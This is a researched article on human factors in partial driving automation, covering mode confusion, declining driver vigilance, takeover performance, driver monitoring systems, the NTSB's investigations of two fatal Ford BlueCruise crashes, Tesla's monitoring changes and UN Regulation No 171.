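Sarter and Woods would rather reduce the number and complexity of modes. Fewer modes give a driver fewer to confuse. The *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* likewise recommends a simpler design as well as better training. Both draw their evidence from errors in complicated systems and do not compare those systems with simplified ones. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods acknowledge that extra modes let people do the same task in different ways as circumstances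 change.

Ford could require BlueCruise drivers to press a button to confirm the mode change at 80 mph, instead of having the car switch automatically. But the car would need a default until the driver pressed the button, and continuing hands-free at 85 mph would be worse than switching. Ford could also drop the hands-free mode, which would eliminate the confusion but also remove the feature that customers pay for. A smaller change would be to add a chime or a pulse in the seat at the moment of the switch, which would alert a driver who was watching the truck.

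Clearer names may give drivers more accurate expectations before they set off. Carsten and Martens suggested that the name "Autopilot" may have contributed to a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. AP reports that Tesla has since added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, after experts and regulators complained that the old name was misleading. Drivers can learn from the new name that they have to supervise, but not which functions are on at a given moment.

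Owners can also mix up two products from the same company. In the Katy crash, the car was using FSD, but the victim's family said the driver had told police he had engaged Autopilot, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. Tesla says Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, while FSD also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Nothing published so far suggests that the names contributed to that crash, but a driver who mistook Autopilot for FSD could wait for the car to stop at a red light instead of braking.

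Training and practice help with routine use. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, the six pilots still in training made nine errors in which they entered a new target but forgot to activate the mode that would follow it. The 14 experienced pilots made only two. Experience helped much less with rare events, since most of the 20 pilots got the aborted takeoff wrong. Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots need to practice changing modes in realistic situations, because they may not recall memorized facts about the system when they need them.

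Airlines can train their pilots for this in a simulator, but most car owners get a manual. The Mach-E's manual left out the 65 mph rule, so even a driver who studied every page would have had an incorrect mental model of the system.

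## How supervising drivers lose awareness

A driver who knows which mode the car is in may still fail to brake for a stopped car, because supervising is hard to do well for long. Researchers call a person "out of the loop" when they have stopped following a process that automation is running. Drivers can lose awareness in at least four ways, several of which can occur on the same drive.

| Cause | A driver approaching a car stopped in the lane |
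|---|---|
| Declining vigilance | Faces the road but is slow to notice the car after a long, uneventful drive |
| Reliance on the automation | Sees the car and expects the automation to brake |
| Another task | Is reading a message |
| Loss of steering feedback | Sees the car and takes over, but steers too much or too little |

A remedy for one cause may not work for another. For example, a reminder to look up can help a driver who is texting, but not one who is already looking at a stopped car ahead and waiting for the automation to respond to it.

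### Watching for rare hazards

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists have studied this effect, called the vigilance decrement, since Mackworth's research on radar operators in the 1940s. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in automated driving. Twenty-two young adults sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes past cars waiting at intersections. They had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw a car stopped in a dangerous position, which the automation could not detect. They detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Will automated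 vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly and found the monitoring difficult and stressful.

The stress suggests that watching is tiring rather than just dull. A second experiment, with 60 drivers, tested this by making the task busier for some of them. A waiting car appeared every two or four seconds, on either alternating or unpredictable sides of the road. Drivers detected fewer hazards when cars came more often or from an unpredictable side, whereas the busier versions should have kept them more alert if boredom caused the decline. In Rice University's *Warning* (2019), Greenlee concludes that drivers are not staying alert enough to take over and that the problem grows with time.

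Even the slower version, in which participants judged 600 cars in 40 minutes, was much busier than most highway driving. The faster version had 1,200 cars in the same time. Each car was visible through fog for a third of a second, and the dangerous ones stuck out into the lane by 38 centimeters. The results are good evidence that demanding supervision tires people, but they do not rule out that boredom reduces awareness on an empty road. *Underload on the Road* reports that vigilance is more likely to decline when a task demands little and its targets are rare.

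False alarms also fell during the second experiment, so in signal detection theory terms, the drivers may have raised their threshold for reporting a hazard, whether or not they also became less able to spot one. Either change would mean more missed hazards on a real road.

*Mind the road*, a simulator study that recorded brain activity, found a weaker effect. Neither time spent driving nor partial automation had a significant overall effect on how fast people responded to hazards, but responses slowed slightly over time under partial automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving. Manual drivers also tired, as their lane-keeping got worse during the drive.

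Better displays might make hazards easier to notice, but short experiments cannot show whether they prevent a decline in vigilance. In the vibrating-vest experiment by Wang and colleagues, the vehicle traveled for only about ten seconds before each hazard, and a tone sounded just before the hazard began. The experiment does show that awareness can fall even when people try harder. Participants reported paying more attention when monitoring drones than when monitoring cars, but rated their understanding of the drones' surroundings lower. The vest significantly raised ratings of understanding when people also had camera views, but not when they used it alone.

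### Why better automation can leave a worse supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Engineers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable at it, but they leave people the parts they cannot automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Taking over from automation is the hardest part of the operator's job, and supervising provides little preparation for it. Skills fade without practice, and the situations that require a takeover tend to be unusual ones that need more skill than normal. The operator also knows less about what is going on, and a driver may have only a few seconds to catch up. Bainbridge, whose examples came from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process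 was doing.

Automation can also hide a developing problem by compensating for it. If a tire slowly loses air and pulls the car to one side, automatic steering could correct for the pull until the system reaches its limit. A driver holding the wheel would have felt the pull getting stronger.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively after it has worked well for a long time. Whether a more reliable system makes driving safer therefore depends on two quantities:

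unhandled failures per mile = automation failures per mile × share of failures the driver misses

A tenfold improvement in the automation reduces unhandled failures only if the share of failures the driver misses grows less than tenfold. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1 percent of the failures. That leaves one unhandled failure every 100,000 miles. If an improved system fails once every 10,000 miles, but its driver has come to rely on it and misses 20 percent of the failures, an unhandled failure occurs every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

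### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it

In 2018, researchers at Volvo Cars published three test-track experiments on how drivers respond when highly reliable automation fails. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not develop driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of an XC90 that steered itself behind another car at up to 70 km/h.

After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Participants could have seen the obstacle from a curve about 14 seconds before reaching it, but the car ahead then hid it again. The swerve revealed it about three seconds before impact. At 70 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 meters per second squared can stop in time only if the obstacle appears at least 2.9 seconds before impact. Participants could also steer around the obstacle.

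| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders during the drive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief, general instructions | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered, only 1 of them before it braked |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual that covered the car's limits | To watch the road | The car did not brake; 5 drivers hit the bag |
| 3 | 60 | Half an hour of training on what the car could not detect | To watch the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | The car did not brake; 16 drivers hit the obstacle |

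Without reminders, some drivers stopped supervising. In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once. One stared at the center of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle.

Reminders made drivers look at the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers in the second and third experiments watched the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments, or 28 percent, crashed. All five who crashed in the second experiment had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. In the third, 9 of the 30 drivers told to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 not told to, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

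Most drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they realized too late that they needed to act. One driver in the second experiment had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the obstacle at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided it. The training had warned drivers that the car could not detect objects on the road, but half an hour of smooth driving seems to have led some of them to discount the warning.

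The Volvo researchers concluded that a driver has to both see the hazard and expect to act. Even a recent mistake by the car may not change what drivers expect. In Volvo's second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag. Six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

Looking away still mattered in the third experiment, where 38 percent of the drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. Some may also have looked toward the obstacle without taking it in. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed it before the car ahead swerved. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so knowing the outcome may have influenced their ratings.

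The experiments show that a driver can meet both of the usual requirements, eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and still not brake. The 28 percent figure is not an estimate for public roads, because the track had no other traffic and some drivers said hitting the target probably would not have been dangerous. No group drove manually, so the experiments cannot show how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation.

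### Other tasks

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies comparing manual with Level 2 driving, 19 of them on real roads. Across 1,482 participants, people using Level 2 were more likely than those driving manually to look away from the road and take up other tasks.

On average, drivers supervising Level 2 automation did not differ significantly from manual drivers in mental workload. But some studies found that Level 2 reduced workload, others found no change, and one found an increase, which its researchers attributed to the demands of supervising for a long time. If supervision takes as much effort as driving, a driver who picks up a phone is adding to a full workload rather than filling idle time.

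Distraction can also result from declining vigilance. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes how people become more prone to drowsiness and distraction as their vigilance falls. If a driver picks up a phone for this reason, taking it away would not restore their vigilance.

A task can delay a driver's takeover even when it doesn't take their eyes off the road. In a simulator experiment by Mole and colleagues, 20 people had to correct the car when its lane-keeping failed without warning. They took over more slowly when they were also listening for certain letters in a spoken sequence, although the car rarely left the road.

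### What drivers lose when they stop steering

Drivers who are steering look where they want the car to go, and their hands follow. When the car steers itself, where the driver looks no longer affects its path. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes this as a breakdown in the coupling between perception and movement. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people with automatic steering looked far ahead more often than manual drivers. But when they took over to avoid an obstacle, they strayed further to the side and came closer to a collision.

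*Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* proposes that drivers may look further ahead because they are less certain where the car is going. People who are steering can predict the car's movement because they are causing it, but supervising drivers lack that information. The extra looking ahead could instead be a benefit of automation, because drivers who do not have to steer have more attention to spare for distant hazards. In that study, however, drivers' gaze moved further ahead even though the drive was predictable, and it stayed within the part of the road that people normally watch in order to steer. They may therefore have been checking the car's path rather than searching for hazards.

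Resting a hand on the wheel probably would not restore the missing information, because the driver's movements still would not control the car. This may be one reason holding the wheel did not help in the Volvo experiments.

### How long it takes to recover

In two laboratory experiments, Lu measured how quickly people can form a picture of traffic they had not been watching. In one, 34 people watched simulated traffic for between 1 and 20 seconds and then placed the cars on a plan of the road. The longer they watched, the better they judged how many cars there were, until their accuracy leveled off between 7 and 12 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 220 meters in 7 seconds and 375 meters in 12.

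In the other experiment, 32 people watched clips, in some of which the car ahead slowed to a standstill, and they also had to choose whether to brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. After watching such a clip for nine seconds, they chose correctly only 75 percent of the time. When they had just one second, the hazard ahead kept them from checking the rear-view mirror, so they knew less about the cars behind. A driver in that position might swerve into a lane without knowing whether it was free.

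These times apply to someone who starts with no knowledge of the traffic, such as a driver absorbed in a phone. A supervising driver who has glanced away for two seconds already knows most of the surrounding traffic. On the other hand, Lu's viewers only had to study the traffic and did not have to control a car afterward.

Drivers may not need to be aware of everything around the car to notice a hazard directly ahead. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave people visual tasks of various lengths, then showed them a road scene and asked them to press a button if they saw a hazard. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. Glaser and colleagues suggest that such hazards capture attention automatically. However, participants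 only had to press a button, whereas choosing between braking and steering also requires knowing what is beside and behind the car.

For the same reason, the time until a driver first touches the wheel is a poor measure of recovery. Lu cites experiments in which drivers took over in as little as one second, far less than the time viewers needed to count the cars. Lu also cites work by Zeeb and colleagues in which drivers quickly moved their hands to the wheel while their awareness was still impaired. Reaching for the wheel is simple, and a driver can do it before knowing why it is necessary.

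Short takeover times may also reflect the emergency rather than the driver's readiness. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 experiments and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent. In one comparison, drivers generally took over faster on the road than in a simulator, though the two sets of times were strongly correlated.

Ranking drivers by how quickly they first touch the wheel can put them in the wrong order. One driver might grab the wheel after 0.8 seconds and swerve into a car in the next lane, while another takes two seconds, checks the mirror and brakes smoothly to a stop. Researchers can judge the quality of a takeover by how close the car came to a collision, how harshly the driver braked or steered, and whether they looked before changing lanes.

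### Evidence from other kinds of automation

Researchers have also tested Bainbridge's argument outside driving. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, with the machine doing more of the work at higher degrees. The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

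| As the degree of automation rose | Average correlation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Self-rated workload | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

On average, more automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed, as Bainbridge had argued. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that more automation reduced it, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

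The trade-off appeared steepest when automation went from supplying information to choosing what to do, as Level 2 systems do when they steer and brake. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six had measured that performance, so this is weak support for a rule about where to stop automating.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use this kind of experimental data to predict how people will perform with complex systems. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. Their objection also applies to driving simulators, where a driver may meet more hazards in an hour than a car owner meets in a year.

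Recordings of ordinary driving can show how people use automation when no experimenter is in the car. For NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, 120 people each borrowed one of ten cars with automated steering and speed control for four weeks. But a more reliable system fails less often, so researchers record fewer failures and can learn less about how drivers respond to them.

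## Warnings about the driver's own attention

Carmakers try to keep supervising drivers alert with driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is paying attention to the road. Their alerts can look and sound like hazard warnings, but they contain no information about the road. A driver who looks away for too long gets the same chime whether the lane ahead is empty or blocked by a stopped car. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024, the driver had received an attention alert less than 30 seconds before impact.

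### How a monitoring system works

Some systems rely on a steering wheel sensor that detects small turning forces from the driver's hands. These forces are only indirect evidence of attention, so many newer cars also have a camera that faces the driver. On the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the camera is on top of the steering column. Software estimates where the driver is looking from their eyes and head position, then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel, the center screen, a side window or the footwell. The driver counts as looking at the road only when their gaze is in the windshield zone.

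While BlueCruise is on, a timer runs whenever the driver's gaze is outside the windshield zone. The NTSB describes what follows:

| Time looking away without a break | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A message in the instrument cluster and a chime, or only the message if the driver is already looking at the cluster |
| 8 seconds | A chime as well, for a driver still looking at the cluster |
| Longer | A continuous sound, and a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel |
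| Still no response | The car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines |

At 70 mph, a car travels 156 meters in the five seconds before the first alert.

Ford designed this system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication. The Mach-E has a separate drowsiness feature, but it relies on detecting irregular steering, so it works only when the driver is steering.

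### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio while its driver followed navigation directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The NTSB could not determine why it had stopped, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol level was nearly four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment. The road was straight and lit, traffic was light, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Another driver had just avoided the Honda by quickly changing lanes.

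The Honda was in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds. The monitoring system alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He was therefore looking away when the Honda came into view.

The second alert came early enough to prevent the crash, when the Ford was about 267 meters from the Honda, roughly twice the distance it needed to stop. But it was only a reminder to look at the road. The driver had received the same kind of alert 21 seconds earlier, before the Honda was in view, and nothing about the second one indicated that it mattered more.

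In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the center screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each. He looked at the road for 0.4 seconds after each of the first two glances and for 0.2 seconds after the third. The monitoring system gave no further alert and classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Neither he nor the car braked or steered, and the Ford hit the Honda, killing its driver.

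Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but the software never requested braking. Nobody knows whether the forward collision warning sounded, because the module that should have recorded it saved no data about the crash. The Ford driver told police he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all." He did not recall any alerts, but this is weak evidence that the warning stayed silent, because he had also forgotten two attention alerts that the car did record.

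The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. It also listed two contributing factors. The first was that the car's automation, including emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the Honda. (Ford's 65 mph rule also prevented the cruise control from responding.) The second was the Honda's position in the lane, which may have resulted from its driver's impairment.

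### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a Toyota Prius sat disabled in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered, and the software requested a collision warning too late to help.

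The Ford driver received one attention alert, 26 seconds before impact. Three seconds after the alert, the monitoring system recorded her eyes as on the road. For the final five seconds, it classified her gaze as on the windshield with high confidence, but an image from the same camera showed her holding what looked like a phone. The NTSB tested another Mach-E and found that its monitoring system could not reliably distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight.

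She was also drunk. The NTSB used a hospital test taken about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter when she crashed, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A laboratory also found cannabis in her blood, but the result was hard to interpret because nobody had documented when the sample was taken.

Her speed also reduced the time she had to react. A driver on that road could see the Elantra from at least 160 meters away, or about five seconds at 71 mph. A sober driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs 3.8 of those seconds to stop, which leaves just over a second to recognize that the car ahead is stationary. At 45 mph, the same driver would have had five seconds to recognize it. She may have seen the Elantra later than the road allowed, because a Hyundai Genesis was ahead of her until it swerved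 around the stopped cars.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol and distracted, likely by her phone. Cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and the distraction stemmed from her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed also contributed, as did Ford's poor integration of its speed assistance with BlueCruise, which let drivers leave the assistance off or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

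### Timing one glance or adding them up

Ford's timer reset whenever the system detected at least 0.2 seconds of gaze toward the road. A system can instead add up all the time a driver spends looking away. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires this for its top ratings. Its rule for short distractions applies when a driver looks away from the road for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds.

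Here are the San Antonio driver's last five seconds under both methods, with both counts starting at zero:

| Glance | Time elapsed | Ford's timer | Total time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road, 0.4 s | 1.8 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Screen, 1.6 s | 3.4 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Road, 0.4 s | 3.8 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| Screen, 1.0 s | 4.8 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road, 0.2 s | 5.0 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

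He looked away for 80 percent of this time, but Ford's timer never got a third of the way to an alert. If he had continued this pattern indefinitely, the timer would never have reached five seconds, while the running total of his time looking away would have reached 10 seconds after 12.4 seconds of driving.

His short glances at the road helped him little. At night, drivers can tell that a car ahead is stopped mainly by seeing its image grow. During the first 0.4-second glance, the Honda's image grew by only about an eighth, to just under one degree across. A driver who looks up so briefly may see a car without realizing that it is stopped.

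A running total might not have prevented this crash either. If the driver looked at the road for two seconds after the alert at 8 seconds, the count would have restarted, and the four seconds he then spent looking away were well short of the 10-second threshold. If he did not, the total could have reached the threshold sooner, but perhaps too late for him to stop. Adding up glances is better suited to detecting a driver who repeatedly looks away over several minutes, before a hazard appears. The NTSB has recommended this method for all new Level 2 cars.

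Designers also have to decide which glances to count. Ford's zones classify a look through the side window before a lane change as looking away from the road. Counting every such check toward the total could set off alerts for careful drivers in heavy traffic.

### What happens over weeks of alerts

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, studied how drivers adapt to attention warnings in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. At that time, Autopilot monitored attention only through a steering-wheel sensor, and drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of the warnings.

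Drivers learned to respond quickly to reminders. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of warnings that escalated past the first reminder fell by 64 percent. But the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent, and drivers spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing other things or with both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel sooner after a reminder ended. Counting only escalations would therefore give the misleading impression that drivers had become much more attentive.

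The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 cases in which the car locked someone out of Autopilot. Every participant received the alerts, so the study cannot show how drivers would have behaved without them. It also provides little evidence about cameras, which measure gaze directly.

In a second experiment, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with its Pilot Assist system than without it. Two of the three groups did so more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, whose cars had updated attention reminders, showed no increase, but its members were distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. IIHS had also recruited them differently, so the reminders may not explain the difference. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an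 earlier IIHS study in which drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports that drivers received a monitoring warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes made by FSD in North America. Tesla says this demonstrates "high driver attentiveness", but a driver can be inattentive without setting off a warning. By Tesla's measure, the San Antonio driver would have counted as attentive when he crashed, because his last alert had come eight seconds earlier.

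Tesla's document also reports that in more than 90 percent of lane changes by its engineering cars in Europe, the driver checked a mirror, a side window or the screen before the car crossed the line. This is more direct evidence of attention, but it comes from engineering drivers, who may supervise more carefully than ordinary owners.

### Whether gaze shows understanding

Monitoring systems detect obvious inattention, such as closed eyes or phone use, better than they detect what a driver knows about the traffic. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes a first step toward detecting that knowledge. Software matches the driver's gaze with an image from the forward camera and identifies the object the driver is looking at, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light.

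The match between the driver's gaze and an object is often uncertain. If the estimated gaze direction is off by three degrees, the error at 50 meters is 2.6 meters, enough that a system can mistake a glance at a parked car for a glance at the pedestrian next to it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, describes systems that allow for this uncertainty by replacing the line of sight with a cone. A wider cone is more likely to include the object the driver looked at, but also objects the driver did not notice.

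Even a perfect match would not settle the question, because a driver can look at an object without noticing it, or can expect the car to steer around it, as one driver in the Volvo experiments did.

Drivers can also notice things without looking directly at them, and forget things they have looked at. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) found that earlier predictions based on gaze movements alone were unsatisfactory. Its model improved on them by including the properties of each object, the driver's peripheral vision and the limits of short-term memory. Software using such a model could account for a driver who notices a large truck in peripheral vision but forgets a cyclist after checking several other cars.

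In *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) calculated separate scores for perception, comprehension and projection from drivers' gaze. All three, and an overall score, correlated significantly with how well people drove in virtual reality. But skilled drivers may both look around more effectively and drive better, so the correlations do not show that the scores measure understanding. The correlations may also be weaker in supervised driving, where the car's performance depends much less on where the driver looks.

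### Warning only of what the driver has not seen

A car that tracks both hazards and the driver's gaze could reduce unneeded warnings by warning only about pedestrians the driver has not looked at. The software would have to detect each hazard, check whether the driver had looked at it, and estimate whether they still remembered it. It would warn them if they had not looked at the hazard or had probably forgotten it.

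Suppose a driver meets 100 hazards, looks at 80 of them and fails to recognize 8 of those 80 as dangerous. An ordinary system that detects every hazard gives 100 warnings, 72 of them unneeded. A system that warns only about hazards the driver has not looked at gives 20 warnings, all needed, but it gives no warning about the 8 that the driver looked at and misjudged.

The San Antonio driver might have been one of those eight. He looked toward the road for 0.4 seconds when the Honda was about 120 meters ahead, and a system that treated any glance as attention could have canceled its warning then. A safer design would use gaze to delay a warning rather than cancel it, and would sound the alert if the driver had not begun to respond by the last moment when braking could help.

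This approach, like the gaze-guiding display that Shleibik and colleagues proposed, works only for hazards the car has detected. There is little evidence yet that such systems prevent crashes. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, researchers often measure how well each part works but judge the whole system on only a few illustrative scenes.

### Tesla's looser monitoring

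Tesla has relaxed its attention monitoring several times after owners complained. In 2025, one owner wrote that they could not glance at the screen to add a navigation stop "without getting yelled at", and Elon Musk replied, "You're right." Owners found the next update less strict, according to Teslarati's *Tesla seems to have fixed one of Full Self-Driving's most annoying features*. Musk confirmed that version 14.3.3, released in May 2026, would warn drivers about their attention much less. But a Teslarati reviewer found that it was still stricter about attention in the faster driving profiles, "Hurry" and "Mad Max".

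FSD v15 relaxes monitoring in those profiles too. The release notes quoted by Teslarati list "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles" under "Improved driver monitoring", but do not specify how much longer a driver in these profiles may now look away. The camera can also track attention more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, a more clearly useful change listed in the same item.

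Tesla's official position is that the driver must watch the road at all times. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the company's caution that no FSD feature can replace an attentive driver. In its submission to European regulators, Tesla describes monitoring as mandatory, with escalating warnings and then a controlled stop if the driver does not respond. But some of its public statements have conflicted with that position. In a document from its FSD investigation, NHTSA cites an August 2025 statement that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

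Tesla says v15 improved its "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. An improvement that large could outweigh even a steep drop in attention. If 100 critical failures fell to 4, drivers who missed all 4 would still miss fewer than drivers who had missed 5 of the original 100. But Tesla has not explained how it defines a critical intervention or what it compared v15 with, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

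A fleet-wide average would not answer the question for the faster profiles anyway, because a car travels farther during a glance and needs more room to stop at higher speeds. In two seconds, it covers 58 meters at 65 mph and 72 meters at 80 mph. Tesla could also have improved the driving software without relaxing the monitoring, and drivers would then have been more likely to catch the remaining failures.

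## What rules and safety ratings require

In countries that apply UN vehicle rules, carmakers must tell drivers whether supervised automation is on, what it is about to do, when it reaches its limits and when to look back at the road. The rules do not require carmakers to show which hazards the car has detected. The United States has no federal performance standard specifically for partial automation.

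The UN rules for Level 2 are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets vehicle standards for markets that include the EU, the UK and Japan. Carmakers must get a system approved under these rules before selling it. UNECE has already expanded the regulation twice:

| Version | Status | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since September 2024 | Hands-on driving, with maneuvers that the driver orders or confirms |
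| 01 series | In force since September 2025 | Hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h; with hands on the wheel, motorway maneuvers that the car starts by itself |
| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026 | Maneuvers that the car starts by itself, hands-free on motorways and hands-on elsewhere |

Spain's official gazette, the BOE, contains the text of the 01 series. *Briefing* (2026), from the road safety group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), describes what the 02 series adds. Countries have six months to object to an amendment, so the 02 series cannot take effect before late December 2026.

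A clause that uses "shall" is a firm requirement, while one that uses "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which the car cannot comply.

### Whether the automation is on

The car must show whether the system is "active" or in "stand-by" (switched on but not controlling the car). The system must be off each time the driver starts the car. When the driver switches it off, no other system may automatically take over steering or speed control, so the driver is not left with cruise control still running.

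The regulation prohibits designs that cause mode confusion with the car's other systems, but its own rules on overrides could cause such confusion. After a driver overrides the speed control with the accelerator, the system must resume by itself, as the cruise control did in Degani's near-accident. Under the original text, assistance returned after braking only when the driver asked for it. Under the 01 series, the system may also resume by itself after braking that slows the car by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds. A driver used to ordinary cruise control could tap the brake, assume the automation is off and be surprised when the car speeds up again.

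The 01 series addresses the BlueCruise problem at 80 mph more directly. If a driver accelerates past the limit for hands-free driving, the car must issue either a hands-on request or an alert to take control. A hands-on request would come sooner than the Mach-E's reminder did, but it too can begin as only a visual message.

### What the car is about to do

The car must visually describe any maneuver that needs the driver's confirmation before starting it. Under the 01 series, flashing the turn signal does not count as a description, and the car should not begin the maneuver unless it has detected the driver looking in the appropriate places.

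When the car starts a maneuver by itself, the driver must have time to reject it. Before a lane change, the car must add a sound or vibration to its visual message unless it has determined that the driver saw the message. It must not start a maneuver within seven seconds of telling the driver to look at the road.

The original text suggested giving the driver at least three seconds' notice of a maneuver where possible. The 01 series instead calls for enough time for the driver to understand the maneuver and the traffic. This suits a busy junction better than a fixed number, but it is harder to test.

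### When the car reaches its limits

A system that detects it has gone beyond its limits must go into stand-by and notify the driver immediately. If it detects that it is approaching a limit, it must warn the driver with "appropriate lead time". For hands-free driving, the 01 series requires at least five seconds, which is enough for a driver at 130 km/h to stop if they react in 1.5 seconds and brake hard.

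However, the system only has to "aim to" detect its limits. If it cannot detect one, the carmaker must document this and convince the approval authority that the system is still safe. But the system must be able to detect faults such as a blocked sensor. Whether glare counts as a limit or a blocked sensor could therefore matter in a case like NHTSA's investigation of Tesla.

Carmakers must also explain the system's capabilities and limits in free materials that a non-technical reader can understand. Ford's manual does not mention the company's 65 mph rule, an omission that would be hard to defend under this clause.

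### Hazards the car has detected

The regulation lists seven things the car must tell the driver about, including its status, faults and planned maneuvers. The list does not include detected hazards. If the system detects a risk of collision, it must aim to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, but it does not have to show the driver what it has detected.

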